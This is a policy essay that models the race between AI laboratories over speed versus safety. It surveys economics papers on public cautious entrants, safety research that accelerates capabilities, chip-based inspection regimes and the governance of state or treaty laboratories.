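Suppose several laboratories each divide the same amount of effort between speed and safety. A laboratory's chance of finishing first is its share of everyone's speed. The chance of disaster is whatever fraction of its effort the winner put into speed, so a winner that put in a quarter causes a disaster one time in four. Winning safely is worth 1. A disaster costs every laboratory 1, including the losers. Each laboratory therefore expects

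chance of winning × (1 − own speed share) − overall chance of disaster.

If three laboratories each put 10% into speed, each expects 0.9 ÷ 3 − 0.1 = 0.20. Now one of them doubles its share to 20%. It wins half the time, and the overall chance of disaster rises to 15%, so it expects 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.25. The other two drop from 0.20 to 0.075, which gives them a reason to speed up as well. With N identical laboratories, the race settles down when each has a speed share of

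(N − 1) ÷ (3N − 1).

For three laboratories this is 25%, at which point each has an expected payoff of 0.75 ÷ 3 − 0.25 = 0. All three would do better at 10%, but none can stay there while the others are free to speed up.

A fourth laboratory raises the speed share to 27%, and each laboratory now expects to lose 0.09. A laboratory would still be worse off if it quit, because the other three would keep racing with a 25% chance of disaster, and it would face that danger with no chance of winning.

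| Who is racing | Speed share of the ordinary laboratories | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary laboratories | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Three ordinary laboratories | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Four ordinary laboratories | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Three ordinary laboratories and a new public one fixed at 10% | 25.4% | 23.6% |
| Two ordinary laboratories and a third that has committed to 10% | 22.0% | 19.8% |

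Adding a cautious public laboratory makes the competition slightly safer. The private laboratories speed up very slightly because they have another rival, but the public one sometimes wins, and the outcome is safer when it does. Making an existing competitor cautious helps much more, because the other two then slow down. A government might therefore do more good by buying a leading company and changing its priorities than by founding a new laboratory.

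To reduce the risk, the public laboratory has to be much more careful than its rivals. If it put 20% of its effort into speed instead of 10%, it would still be safer than any of them but would no longer reduce the risk. It also has to be big enough to win sometimes. With a tenth of a private laboratory's resources, it would lower the chance of disaster only from 25% to 24.9%, and EFAI will have far less than a tenth of what the leading companies spend.

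This model leaves out a lot, including laboratories' ability to watch and respond to one another, and any benefit of finishing early other than beating a rival.

### When a cautious entrant helps

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a fuller version of this race in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They assume that firms see enormous value in reaching AGI first, that unsafe AGI could cause an existential catastrophe, and that each firm must split limited resources between speed and safety, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work. In their model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

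The paper also finds that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, as the four laboratories did in the simple example. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain why some company leaders warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. Their calls for regulation could also be sincere, since a rule that binds everyone relieves them of the pressure to cut corners.

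A larger potential catastrophe might not deter firms from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and finds that a larger potential catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy AGI at an expected loss. The simple example gives a similar result. If the loss from a disaster were 3 instead of 1, three laboratories would cut their speed share to 14%, but they would still race, even though each would now expect to lose by doing so.

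In the working paper, giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, the extra resources also make the outcome safer, because firms spend some of them on safety, but with more firms than that they make it more dangerous. This matters for plans like Europe's, which hand out public computing time and encourage start-ups. The same subsidy could help in an industry of three firms and do harm in an industry of ten, and nobody knows the critical number for the real industry.

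Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors list cautious public entry among the policies that can improve welfare "in some environments". A government project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private developers to be more careful. For this to work, rivals must believe the project will be cautious and must care who wins. UChicago Harris says Switzerland is advancing a similar approach. If that means Apertus, the Swiss public model, it is a weak example, because no leading company would slow down in response to a model so far behind its own.

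Economists also disagree about how strongly rivals would respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three laboratories during the period when AI takes over AI research. In the main scenario, each laboratory spends half its computing on making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, an assumption taken from a forecasting group's scenario. If one laboratory almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only to 35% of their computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule requiring all three to make the same cut would lower it to 6%, so restraint by one laboratory achieves only 27% of that reduction.

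Restraint by one laboratory can even make its rivals speed up. In Gan's model, this happens when the restraint is slight and the winner's prize is small compared with what every surviving laboratory keeps. These results are for a leading laboratory that slows down, which is a more favorable case than a newcomer that was never in the lead. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* attributes most of the expected gains from an international project to a monopoly on AGI development, which a public laboratory competing with companies would not have.

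Competition can also make firms wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experience, so that too few enter. It also finds that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are closely related. This modestly supports EFAI's interest in new kinds of model, since another version of the same design would probably intensify the race more.

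### How the genome project reacted to a rival

These models mostly assume that a public entrant stays cautious, but in the genome project both sides cut corners once Celera entered the race. The shortcuts did little lasting damage because the public laboratories could correct their draft, whereas developers may not get a second chance with an AI system that has escaped control.

The public scientists had no financial stake in the outcome and still didn't want to lose. A minister who has put a billion euros into an AI laboratory will want to know why it trails a company in California, and the easiest answer is to promise a faster schedule. Before it had a rival, the laboratory would need to decide which tests it would never skip and make those tests hard to change.

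Governments have their own reasons to compete over AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a contest between the United States and China could become a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. They also think China does not yet seem set on a race to superintelligence, which leaves time to avoid provoking it into one. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that the country can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Even if a multinational laboratory's scientists were careful, Beijing might see the laboratory as an alliance against China if China were not a member.

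In Gan's model, if all the laboratories publish their capability findings immediately, none can get ahead, and they slow down to the pace of the common rule. This works only if everyone publishes. If a public laboratory were the only one to publish its capability research, private developers could add its findings to their own, as Celera could with the genome project's data. They would all become more capable and keep their leads over one another. A consortium therefore has good reason to publish its safety research and be slower to publish methods for making models stronger, if it can tell the two apart.

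### Separating safety from general ability

Some methods that began as safety research have made AI products much more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly because many goals are hard to write as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI used the method on language models. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method then helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use, and ChatGPT's success brought a great deal of money into the competition to build AI.

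Even research meant only to explain how models work can have this effect. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a model that detect a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. Later that year a Stanford-led team designing an alternative to the standard architecture used tests based on this ability to find out why such alternatives performed worse, and then improved its design.

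The original research may still have been justified. Companies would probably have soon found a way to make chatbots follow instructions anyway, and a model that ignores instructions is hardly safe. A method should be judged by how much safety it adds compared with how much it speeds up development. Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of this trade-off. In the main scenario, the monthly risks add up to a total hazard of 1.39, and finishing a month sooner adds about 0.083, or 6%. A safety method that also brought the finish forward by a month would have to remove about 6% of the hazard to break even. The answer is nearly the same when the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%. The scenario is invented, but a consortium could make the same comparison for each project it funds.

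Safety research can also speed up the race even when it doesn't make models more capable, because it makes racing less frightening. In Gan's scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same pace. But they respond by putting more computing into capabilities, so the chance falls only to 66%. This removes a quarter of the benefit, though the research is still well worth doing.

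Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. In their model, two firms can see each other's progress and change speed at any time, and danger arises only when the leading firm's AI is ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms always race when the danger is low, but when it is high enough, both can keep to the pace of safety research because each knows the other will respond if it speeds up. Faster safety progress makes this restraint easier to sustain, because a firm gives up less by waiting, but a race always remains possible.

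The two models differ mainly in whether a laboratory can reward a rival for slowing down. Gan's laboratories can't, because each chooses a fixed share of computing and sticks to it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can, but restraint becomes harder when a firm can hide its best models for a while. Companies do keep unreleased models, so a safety laboratory would do more good if somebody could also check what the companies had.

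Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* tries to separate dangerous abilities from helpful ones, rather than safety research from capability research. It would give an international project a monopoly only on very large training runs aimed at particular abilities. The main one is automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to manage. The others involve developing technologies that could cause a catastrophe, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build other AI systems.

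Governments would pay for AI that helps people cope with rapid change, such as systems that forecast, analyse policy or find agreements that benefit both sides. They could offer prizes, promise to buy a system that meets a standard, or build one themselves. Outsiders would have less reason to race if they shared in the benefits. Some of these abilities are useful to a country even when a rival has them, since a system that finds a good treaty helps both countries that sign it.

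The essay accepts that someone might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited things. The summary of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes its author as uncertain whether the plan is technically feasible. The doubt is reasonable, because today's models learn to write policy papers and programs in the same training run, and it is hard to say when help with programming becomes AI research. A safety laboratory would also want an AI that could run thousands of safety experiments, but such an AI would be very good at running other AI experiments too, which is the ability the plan restricts most tightly. The laboratory could perhaps use such a system under guard, but it could hardly give it away.

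The separation is easier for smaller projects, such as procedures for reporting accidents. A forecasting system can also be useful without being able to design chips. A consortium could start with such work and hold back anything doubtful until outside reviewers had looked at it.

### The case for inspection first

Some critics think that governments shouldn't build a laboratory, because the bottleneck in AI safety is enforcement. A laboratory could discover an excellent safety method and have no power to make anyone use it. It would also take up money and political attention for years, and it might end up as one more developer. These critics want governments to agree on red lines that no developer may cross and then create a body to inspect for violations, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites without building reactors.

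Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a strict agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances until development could go ahead safely, while leaving people free to use the safe AI that already exists. If it worked, it would restrain the least careful developer, which a joint laboratory can't do.

Inspectors could begin with chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear technology has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could register the chips and audit the largest data centres. Inspectors could also send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late response might mean the chip was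 being used for an undeclared training run. Countries that refused inspection would lose access to the best chips.

Other models support this emphasis on checking. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that will both eventually stop if they can see each other stop. If the news travels too slowly, they may race until disaster comes. But faster detection can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development but makes the last stage less stable. Inspectors would therefore need the most authority near the end, when governments would be least willing to grant it.

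The best reply to the critics is that inspectors need a science of testing. An IAEA inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is. Nobody has a comparable way to test whether a model would deceive its owners, and Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI as imprecise and often wrong. According to the petition, as quoted by Fortune (2026), the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The petition calls for an effort to develop those tools, which amounts to a research programme.

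Counting chips avoids this difficulty only for a while. If the computing needed to reach a given ability keeps falling by a factor of 2.8 each year, then in three years a developer could reach today's danger level with about 1/22 of the computing. Inspectors would then have to watch many more data centres or judge models by what they can do.

This reply justifies a laboratory for testing and safety research, but not a public developer of frontier models. A joint testing laboratory would support an inspectorate instead of competing with it for attention.

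The two could also start together. Nuclear history offers little support for the idea that red lines have to come first. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and part of its purpose was to help members use nuclear technology. Belfield similarly wants an AI agency to share research and access as well as monitor safeguards, so countries would get something in return for letting inspectors in. Belfield's plan ends with a joint public-private project, led by the United States and its allies, that would take over frontier training. Belfield warns that building these institutions could take decades, which may be too slow.

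Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has supported both approaches. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces an interview at Davos in January 2026, in which he said he would back a pause if every other developer joined. He also hoped for an international equivalent of CERN, where the best scientists would take "the final steps" to AGI together, with help from philosophers, social scientists and economists. The journalist Robert Wright pointed out that this was easy to say, since nobody expects all the competitors to agree. Hassabis's remarks still suggest that he sees scientific collaboration as something for the last stage, when mistakes would do the most harm, rather than as a way for latecomers to catch up.

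By July, Hassabis was proposing something closer to an inspectorate. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. It would test AI models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. Testing would be voluntary at first and take place about 30 days before launch, with companies providing most of the money (InternetUA, *Контроль за найпотужнішим ШІ*, 2026). Hassabis thought an ordinary government agency would be too slow and too poor, and that global agreement would take too long. In August, he was stepping back from the daily running of DeepMind and pressing for independent oversight (Cyprus Mail, *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table*, 2026). A US-led tester is more achievable than a world laboratory, but a test 30 days before launch comes too late to stop a company from using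 a dangerous model internally.

### What would restrain a state-owned developer

Agafonow and Pérez (2026) compare the race for AGI to Hardin's overgrazed pasture. The important difference is that AI developers add danger, much as factories pollute shared air, instead of depleting a resource as herders do. Each developer keeps the profit from moving faster, but everyone shares the extra risk.

Agafonow and Pérez then ask whether OpenAI's unusual structure could produce self-restraint. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2019 it created a business that could take investors' money but remained under the non-profit board's control. They conclude that the arrangements meant to keep financial backers out of its decisions have failed to restrain the pursuit of profit. In November 2023 the board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but he was back within days after nearly all the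 staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. This suggests that the arrangements failed because the board depended on employees with valuable shares and on Microsoft, which supplied both money and computing.

A state-owned laboratory would remove some of these pressures, because it would have no investors and its staff would have no shares to protect. But public ownership doesn't make an organisation careful. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat until the 1990s. The laboratory had no shareholders, but it worked in secret on a weapon for the state, and no outsider could inspect it.

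The United States had a milder version of this problem with civilian nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. An AI consortium should separate them from the start. If the governments that want a successful model also choose the people who judge its safety, those people will come under pressure whenever the project falls behind. An inspectorate with its own budget and members from outside the consortium could examine the public laboratory on the same terms as a private one.

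A treaty could also bind the laboratory more tightly than OpenAI's charter bound OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI rearranged its ownership with the consent of two American states, whereas changing a treaty can require every member's agreement. Treaty organisations change slowly, which makes them bad at keeping up with companies but could make the laboratory's promise of caution easier to believe. Rivals have to believe that promise before they slow down. This would work only if the treaty contained specific limits, such as a ban on training beyond a certain point without the inspectors' approval. If it only required the laboratory to be safe, managers could reinterpret "safe" whenever a competitor got ahead.

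Agafonow and Pérez also want controls outside the developer. They would restrict access to critical chips as tightly as access to uranium, supplying only authorised laboratories, and would require developers to isolate AGI systems from the outside world. Both rules could apply to a public laboratory, and the first would give inspectors a way to stop it without having to persuade its managers.

Courts would be less help against an international consortium than against a private company. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed liability can deter a private company from deploying unsafe AGI. But international organisations such as CERN generally have immunity from national courts. Unless the consortium's members waived that immunity and set money aside for claims, a hospital harmed by its model could have a weaker case than one harmed by a company's model.
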